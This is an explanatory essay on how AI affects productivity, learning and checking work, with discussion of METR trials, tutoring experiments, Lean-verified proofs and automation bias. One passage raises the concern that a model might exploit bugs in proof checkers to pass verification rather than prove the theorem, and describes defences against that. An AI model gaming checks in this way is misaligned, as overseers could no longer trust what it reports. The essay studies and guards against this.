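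People add more when the work is less well defined than a diagnosis with a known answer. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including two of the strongest available, tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. In office work of this kind, a person who corrects and completes the model's draft is doing something the model can't yet do reliably. Someone also has to decide what the work is for. MAI-DxO can name a disease, but whether an 85-year-old should have surgery for it depends partly on what she wants from the years she has left.

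### Is the work faster?

Speed is easier to measure than quality, and people are bad at judging their own speed. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large public software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

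For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers' forecasts implied that it would take 76 minutes with AI, and their estimates after the study implied that it had taken 80. It actually took 119 minutes. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting 61 minutes and machine learning researchers 62.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers already knew their code extremely well, so they had little to gain from a model's help, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code, which gave the model a lot to get wrong. The researchers warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models. The gap between how fast the programmers thought they worked and how fast they did work may be the more lasting finding. Even after weeks of using AI in their own daily work,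 these skilled programmers were wrong about whether it had saved them any time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
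| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. By late 2025 many programmers did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and those who expected the most from it were the most likely to stay out of the trial. The lower pay probably also discouraged them, since the first trial had paid $150 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking". So programmers had probably become faster with AI, but their reluctance to work without it had made the speed-up harder to measure.

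Surveys avoid that problem but bring back the older one. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. The same people estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Both estimates could be right, since a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might add little to the project. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may just have been influenced by the trial's findings.

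Records of actual work have a similar weakness. Another analysis by METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code sped up seven of METR's technical staff by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they used it for. The analysis describes this as a soft upper bound, because people choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided the problem of people's reluctance to work without AI by giving every participant a model. Researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people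 work with either one than without AI. It also covered only one task, on which success can be measured by timing the software.

METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the main estimate as roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. But a doubling at a leading AI company would be hard to reconcile with AI still slowing skilled programmers down, so the 2025 result is best read as applying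 only to early 2025.

### What can people do afterwards without the model?

To find out, researchers have to take the model away and test the person, as some of the calculator studies did with calculators.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment of this kind with a language model. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. About fifty classes practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, each in one of three ways. Some pupils had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and common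 mistakes.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than pupils with only their books, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. Everyone then sat an exam without any help. Compared with pupils who had used only books, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower, and those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch", asking for answers instead of working them out. GPT Tutor removed nearly all of the harm, but its large advantage in practice had also vanished by the exam, so its pupils had learned about as much as they would have from a textbook. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots a great success. Pupils who used GPT Base had learned less but did not think so.

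Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All of them then took a quiz without the assistant. Those who had been allowed to use it for the tasks averaged 50 per cent, and the others averaged 67 per cent. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise a machine that writes it. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been chance.

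The quiz tested what people remembered within minutes of first using the Trio library. Someone who used Trio every day would learn much of it eventually, with or without an assistant. The assistant was also weaker than the coding agents of late 2026, which can do far more of the work on their own. Using one of those agents would probably increase the gain in speed, and it might also increase the loss in learning, since the programmer would have less to do.

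*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a study of essay writing, became much more famous, though its evidence is weaker. It divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three equal groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT (also running on GPT-4o), with a search engine, or with neither. Each person wrote three 20-minute essays over several months while electrodes on their scalp recorded their brain's electrical activity. The recordings showed the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group and the strongest in the group without tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

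The failure to quote is easy to believe, because people remember sentences better if they wrote them. The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Weaker connectivity during a task may just mean that the person was doing less of the work, as we would expect of someone using a calculator for long division. It doesn't show that the person has lost an ability.

Kosmyna and colleagues looked for a lasting effect in a fourth session, where ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT. Only 18 people returned, nine in each group. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the unaided group had shown by its third essay, which the researchers described as "cognitive debt". But the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already practised twice, so lack of practice could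 explain much of the difference. With so few people and so many pairs of electrodes to compare, some differences would also appear by chance. The results justify a larger study but are poor evidence that chatbots damage the brain.

Reviews of classroom research are much more positive. Voinea and colleagues list four recent meta-analyses, led by Deng, Huang, Liu and Wang, which overall found moderate to large gains in achievement among students who used language models. Motivation and higher-order reasoning also improved moderately. Huang's team found the strongest effects on knowledge and skills, and smaller, less robust effects on students' autonomy.

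These averages conflict with the Turkish experiment less than they seem to. Most of the pooled studies lasted only a few weeks and had no follow-up tests, so they provide little evidence of what students retained. They also used models in very different ways, and it is hard to separate the effect of the model from that of a newly designed lesson, as it was in the calculator research. When students could use the model during the test, their scores partly measured the model, as with calculators. The Turkish trial covered only one subject at one school, but it tested pupils without the chatbot, which matters more for judging what they had learned than the number of studies in a review.

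### Which ways of using a model keep people thinking?

Programmers in the same experiment, using the same assistant, got very different results depending on what they asked it for. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and grouped the participants by how they had used the AI. Those who had it write all the code finished fastest but scored below 40 per cent on the quiz. People who started by themselves and gradually handed over the rest also scored below 40 per cent, as did people who kept asking the assistant to fix their errors. Programmers who asked only about concepts, and wrote and fixed the code themselves, averaged 65 per cent or more and finished faster than every other group except those who delegated everything.

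A few programmers had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood how the code worked, and they also did well on the quiz. But each group had only two to seven people, and the researchers didn't assign people to them. More capable or more curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which pupils got hints and which got answers.

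There is less evidence for the common advice to try a problem alone before asking a model. In Kosmyna's fourth session, people who had written without tools and then received ChatGPT remembered their essays better than those who had started with ChatGPT and then lost it, and their brains showed more widespread activity. But they were returning to topics they had already written about, so they could recall their earlier ideas and compare them with the model's. That may be why trying first helps, but nine people are too few to settle it. The baker who wrote down her own case for Sunday opening also had ideas to compare with the model's.

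Starting with a model's draft doesn't always do harm. Voinea and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lu's team in which students who revised AI-generated drafts showed stronger critical thinking and more confidence than students who wrote on their own. Revising a draft can take a lot of thought if the student looks for what is wrong with it. They also cite Kasneci's team, who observed that students who brainstormed with a model produced a wider range of ideas but struggled to develop them in depth without further guidance. So a model may be useful early on for finding options, if the person then chooses one and develops it.

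Users can't easily tell when they have stopped learning. Voinea and colleagues connect this to an older finding in psychology, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how a familiar device works until someone asks them to explain it. People who solve a problem with outside help may credit their own understanding. A fluent explanation makes this mistake easier, because following an argument feels much like being able to produce it. Users can test whether they understand an answer or are mostly relying on the model's text by closing the chat and explaining the answer from memory.

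Designers can build some of this effort into the product. Voinea and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask "How confident are you really in my answer?" before the user moves on, or ask the user for the strongest objection to its answer. It could also show its sources and a rough level of confidence, or present competing answers for a group of students to criticise together. GPT Tutor is the only design described here that researchers have tested against an open chatbot in a large randomised trial. The others are plausible, but users could soon start dismissing a question that pops up after every answer.

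All of these features slow the user down, so they suit some tasks better than others. A programmer who needs a one-off script to rename 400 files has little reason to learn how it works and would find hints a nuisance. A student who will face an exam needs hints but has a strong incentive to avoid them the night before homework is due. The pupils in Turkey used GPT Tutor because their school provided it in class. At home, they could open an ordinary chatbot and ask for the answer.

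## How can a person check an idea that a machine produced?

A student who asks a chatbot to solve x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 and gets the answer 3 can check it in half a minute. Substituting 3 for x gives 27 − 54 + 33 − 6, which is 0, so 3 is a solution. This is verification, which means establishing that an output is correct without relying on trust in its source. The student can do it without knowing how to solve cubic equations. However, the check doesn't show whether there are other solutions, and this equation also has the solutions 1 and 2.

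Checking an idea can be much easier than finding it, but how much easier depends on the kind of idea. Some need one multiplication, some need a large computer running for hours, and some need years of trials with patients. (For others, such as a proposal about what to research next, expert judgement may be all there is.)

### Checking the answer itself

Multiplying two numbers is much easier than working backwards from the product. To find the two primes that multiply to 8,051, a person trying the primes in order has to rule out 22 of them before reaching 83. Someone who has the answer, 83 × 97, needs one multiplication to confirm it.

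The gap grows quickly with the size of the number, and the encryption method RSA depends on it. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. To see how large a key had to be, a security company published several such products as a challenge. In September 2026, two of them were factored within 16 days of each other, both with help from AI. Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu factored the first, which has 260 digits. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits. Eisele (2026) reported in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Claude helped Weis adapt existing software to graphics processors, and that the run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, equivalent to some 1,100 processors running day and night.

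In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) prints the number RSA-896 and its two 135-digit factors, which a computer can multiply in well under a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. Those digits could match by chance, so confirming the factorization requires the full multiplication.

Anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, without reading the code that Claude wrote. The factors would still be correct if the code contained a bug or Claude had described its method wrongly. But multiplying them doesn't confirm the figure of ten days, or the view in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) that 2,048-bit RSA keys are still out of reach of ordinary computers.

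A claim about the past can sometimes be almost as easy to check if it has an exact consequence. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to make and check digital signatures. Each curve depended on a starting number called a seed. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains, the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds and never said where they came from. Some people suspected the NSA had chosen them to create a weakness that only it could exploit.

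Claude answered that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the clock. Valsorda, who had offered a prize for the solution three years earlier, checked this answer by writing his own version of the procedure (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). His program gives drand48 a date and time, collects the output 20 bytes at a time, and treats each batch as a possible seed, rejecting any whose curve fails the standard's requirements. It reaches the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, on the 1,842nd try when drand48 is given 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

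Luck can't explain the match. A 20-byte seed has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values. Two years contain about 2²⁶ seconds, and the program finds each published seed within about 2¹³ tries from the right starting time. Someone who made that many tries for every second of both years would have about a 1 in 2¹²¹ chance of hitting a particular seed by accident.

The check also found that the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody can yet explain why. This would matter if NIST could have planted a weakness by choosing among them, so Valsorda calculated how many options it could have had. He assumed that NIST could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 acceptable seeds, which gives about 2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰ options. The attack that sceptics had described would have needed about 2⁷⁰, so he could rule it out without knowing what happened to the missing seeds.

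### How Lean checks a proof

Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so a computer that tests a trillion of them still has infinitely many left. Only a proof can establish such a claim, and a proof fails if any step is wrong. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to software. Mathematicians most often use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

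A Lean file proving that the sum of two even numbers is even first needs a definition of "even". Here, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The definition is followed by the theorem, which is that if a and b are even, so is a + b. The proof starts from the definition. Since a and b are even, there are whole numbers k and m with a = k + k and b = m + m. So a + b = (k + k) + (m + m), which rearranges to (k + m) + (k + m). This is a whole number added to itself, so a + b is even.

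Lean requires a reason for every step, even the rearrangement. The rearrangement relies on the fact that the order of addition doesn't matter, which is itself a theorem proved from the definition of addition. If the writer had offered k as the number to double, Lean would have rejected the proof, because k + k isn't generally equal to a + b.

Every chain of reasons in a Lean proof ends in a definition, a rule of Lean's logic or an axiom, which is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics written in it needs at most three. One lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. Another treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The third merges things that count as the same, such as 1/2 and 2/4. The list is important because Lean also accepts unfinished proofs with the word "sorry" in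 place of a missing step, and any theorem that relies on such a gap has an extra entry on its list.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof has to pass a final check by a small program called the kernel, so people don't need to trust whatever wrote the proof. A language model can guess and fail a thousand times before it succeeds, and the successful proof is no less reliable for it.

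Writing proofs in this form was very slow until recently, but AI has now made it easier to check mathematics as well as to produce it. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

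### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It concerns the points where the zeta function, which is closely related to the primes, equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of these points lie on a single vertical line, except for the negative even numbers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Someone reading a line a second without stopping would need more than six months to read it.

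People who knew Lean confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after finding that the formal statement is correct, the code compiles and proves that statement, and the proof is valid.

The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed the statement, and because it was older than the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to suit what Claude proved. Dozens of people then compiled the code. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

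A single run of Lean's kernel couldn't establish that the proof was valid, because the kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner describes a spike in bugs found in proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this without being told to, but he still wrote a new checker, con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. The volunteers ran con-leche and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. They ran them on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't run.

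Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which covered the hypothesis and a generalisation that Alpöge and Claude had also proved. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on the three usual axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and an independent checker called nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. Once the proof was in the right format, the nanoda check could be quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded a run of less than 28 minutes.

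Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, so Claude helped to check its own proof. But they relied on the output of ordinary programs. Relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would have been a serious problem. Rubinstein also published his scripts so that other people could repeat the run.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein had checked it by the next day. The statements were identical, the axioms were the same three, and six different kernels accepted the proof after a five-hour run.

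### What people still have to read

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what people think it means, and mistakes there are easy to make. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a short, natural-looking version in Lean that is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

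Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover that mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the writer had stated only the case n = 3, Lean would have accepted a proof of that case, and a careless reader might have thought Lean had checked the whole theorem.

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers written by AI, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but someone who sees a paper with Lean code attached could wrongly assume that it does.

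For the Riemann hypothesis, people only had to read the twenty-odd lines that state the theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them and shows what would go wrong without each condition. The line on the zeta function came from Mathlib, but Alpöge's release supplied its own statements for the generalisation. Two of those statements use "less than" and would be false with "less than or equal to", because they would then include zeros that do lie off the line. A person has to notice such details, but reading twenty lines closely is much less work than reading 17 million.

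Other theorems have much longer statements. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large area of algebra. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved this theorem in Lean, but its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib. The writer at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This is reasonable evidence, but not the kind people expect when they hear that a computer has checked a theorem.

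### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Mathematicians used to become certain of a theorem mainly by understanding its proof, or by trusting colleagues who understood it. The proof checker Lean lets them be certain of a theorem before anyone understands its proof. Rubinstein, for example, is writing a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. Several computers had already accepted the complete proof by that date.

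The 2008 Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture got both kinds of checking within weeks. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the conjecture with a dial wired to a row of switches. In one example, the dial reads 0.1 with every switch off. Switch 4 adds 0.5, switch 3 adds 0.1, and switches 1 and 2 add 0.2 if both are on. A switch's influence is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all settings of the switches. The influence is 0.25 for switch 4, 0.01 for switch 3, and 0.02 each for switches 1 and 2.

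The theorem applies to any dial of this sort that always reads between 0 and 1. If the reading varies a good deal and no large group of switches has to act together, at least one switch has a substantial influence, however many switches there are. The chance that a quantum computer outputs yes behaves like such a dial, with the input bits as the switches. An ordinary computer can therefore look up the influential bits and predict the answer, so for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't need exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one.

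Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, ran an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, had written in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that he has not yet understood the new proof but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone over it and understood it.

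The experts' work helps people understand the proof, which the certificate can't do. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction in August. They could see which earlier lines of work the new proof combined, and they wrote a shorter account of it for other researchers. People who understand how a proof works can try the same idea on another problem, or see that it proves more than the original problem required.

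A month earlier, OpenAI's release had included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

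Whether that matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. For example, Gary Miller's well-known test for prime numbers, devised in the 1970s, always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A programmer who uses the test needs only for the hypothesis to be true, while a mathematician who hopes to build on a proof of it needs to understand why it is true.

### Testing software

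Most work with language models has no formal statement to prove, and people usually check code by running tests. A test gives the program an input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose a model writes a function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function passes tests for 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2028. It fails for 2100, which isn't a leap year because century years must be divisible by 400. The four passing tests showed only that the function was right for those years, while a proof of correctness would have covered every year.

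Tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for some time a leading measure of AI programming, gives a model real problems from public software projects and runs tests on its solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI audited it and concluded that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons, that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. For example, a test may require a particular error message when the task never specified the wording. So a failed test doesn't always mean the code is bad. And if a model passes because it remembers a good solution, the pass is poor evidence of how it will do on a new problem.

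Code that works can still be unwelcome because it duplicates something already in the project or is too tangled for anyone to change later. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, applies a stricter standard, which is whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2, the best in Anthropic's comparison. By this standard, even a leading model's changes fell short about half the time. A maintainer's judgement covers much more than a set of tests, but it takes more of a skilled person's time, and two maintainers may disagree.

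Programmers can formally prove some properties of software. Lean's own website describes how Amazon's cloud company AWS does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Engineers write a model of the system in Lean and prove that the model is secure. They then test the real program by giving it and the model the same inputs and comparing the results. They need this test because the proof is about the model, but customers use the program. This much work makes sense for a system that guards other people's data, but would be excessive for most office scripts.

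### Running the experiment

Nobody can show by calculation alone that a new drug will help a patient. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that rentosertib had entered a Phase 3 trial, which it calls the first for a drug from generative AI.

Early drug trials mainly look at safety, dosage and signs of benefit in small groups. Phase 3 trials are larger and usually compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or an existing treatment. Without that comparison, a doctor couldn't tell whether a patient improved because of the drug or would have improved anyway. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

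Factoring RSA-896 took ten days, and checking the answer by multiplying the factors took less than a second. Testing a drug is often the longest part of developing it, and a better model can't shorten the test much because researchers have to wait to see how the drug affects people's lungs. The result is also less certain than a multiplication. A trial estimates the average effect in the people who took part, some of whom may not benefit, and a rare side effect may appear only after many more people have taken the drug. AI could still save much time by choosing better candidates, because most drugs that enter trials fail.

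### Tracing a claim to its source

The practical way to check an everyday factual claim is to look up its source and find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether its author was in a position to know. A fluent paragraph may contain a dozen claims, and one may be wrong even if the other eleven are correct.

References can look convincing and still fail this check. Moshkovitz complained that in OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, "The citations are often irrelevant and confusing". The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it could be used, even though other results seemed to prevent this. The formal proof didn't depend on the quality of the citations, so Lean could still confirm the theorem. Most documents don't come with a formal proof. If a model's summary of tenancy law cites the wrong ruling, the tenant may have nothing else to rely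 on.

A claim can also be false even when it has a real source. Before Claude's discovery, the best account of the elliptic-curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas of the National Security Agency had made them from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anyone who traced the story would have found that it came from a genuine recollection by someone close to the events, who said he did not know the details. That was weak evidence, but it took an exact reconstruction of the seeds to show that the story was wrong.

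### When does checking cost too much?

A model saves time on a task if

asking time + checking time + (chance of failure × time to redo the work) < time to do the task oneself.

Suppose a report would take someone an hour to write. Asking a model for it takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 20. Three times in ten the result is unusable, and the person has to spend the hour writing the report anyway. On average, using the model takes 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes, which is 17 minutes less than writing the report alone. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 68 minutes, and writing the report alone is faster. The model saves time only if checking takes less than 37 minutes.

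Even an unreliable model is worth trying if its answers can be checked very quickly. If checking takes no time, as with a multiplication, using a model that fails nine times in ten takes 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59 minutes on average, slightly less than the hour the task takes without it. If checking takes 45 minutes, the model saves time only if it fails less than once in six attempts.

The sum is right only if checking catches every failure. Suppose a 5-minute skim replaces the 20-minute check but catches only half of the bad reports, and each one it misses causes three hours of trouble later. The average becomes 5 + 5 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.15 × 180 = 46 minutes, so skimming takes longer overall than checking carefully. It would probably feel faster, because the trouble comes later and doesn't seem like part of the task. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought that AI had saved them time when it had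 slowed them down, so people's impressions are a poor guide to these figures.

Some tasks don't fit the formula because the person couldn't do them alone. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so they couldn't realistically estimate how long a proof would take them without Claude. They could still use Claude's proof because Lean could check it. A patient asking about a rare disease, or a small business owner asking about foreign tax law, may be equally unable to do the work alone and have no such checker.

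## What happens when the checker knows less than the machine?

Suppose a town council asks a language model whether to make its buses free. The model recommends it in four fluent pages on lost fares, traffic, air quality and other towns' experience. No program like Lean can confirm the recommendation, and the council can't test it without running free buses for a year or more. The councillors have to judge the argument themselves, although the model's training text probably included more transport research than any of them has read. Most advice about strategy, policy and research is similarly hard to check, and so are many diagnoses.

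### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The students who accepted a rigged calculator's wrong answers made errors of commission. A councillor who never asks about bus maintenance because the model's report left it out makes an error of omission.

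In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to test how people respond to a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Their first study had 359 participants, of whom 238 could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent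 when it was set to be wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for people working alone.

One further study set a 30-second limit for each puzzle. In another, participants received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The table's last two columns cover people who consulted the assistant at least twice.

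| Condition | Correct without the assistant | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 30-second limit | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| No reward or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Reward and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

Reward and feedback helped a good deal, but people who consulted the assistant under those conditions still followed 58 per cent of its wrong answers.

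Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting a machine's answer as one's own judgement with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps reasoning about the task as a whole. The experiments can't fully separate the two, because they recorded people's answers but not their thinking. Someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would be recorded the same way as someone who copied the answer.

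Following the assistant was also fairly reasonable, because ChatGPT gets most such puzzles right and people had no reason at the start to suspect that someone had tampered with it. In the first study, the assistant raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way however reliable it was, it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. But an average counts all mistakes equally, and a council may care far more about one disastrous decision than about several slightly better ones.

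Anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds by adding 5 cents to $1.05, but work is usually harder to check. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. People judged their own thinking, and the survey can't show that trust in AI reduced it, because people may trust a model most with routine tasks that need little thought anyway. But a person who knows less than the model has good reason to be confident in it and little reason to be confident in themselves, the combination associated with the least critical thinking.

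A checker who knows less than the machine can always say "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to do so, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy.

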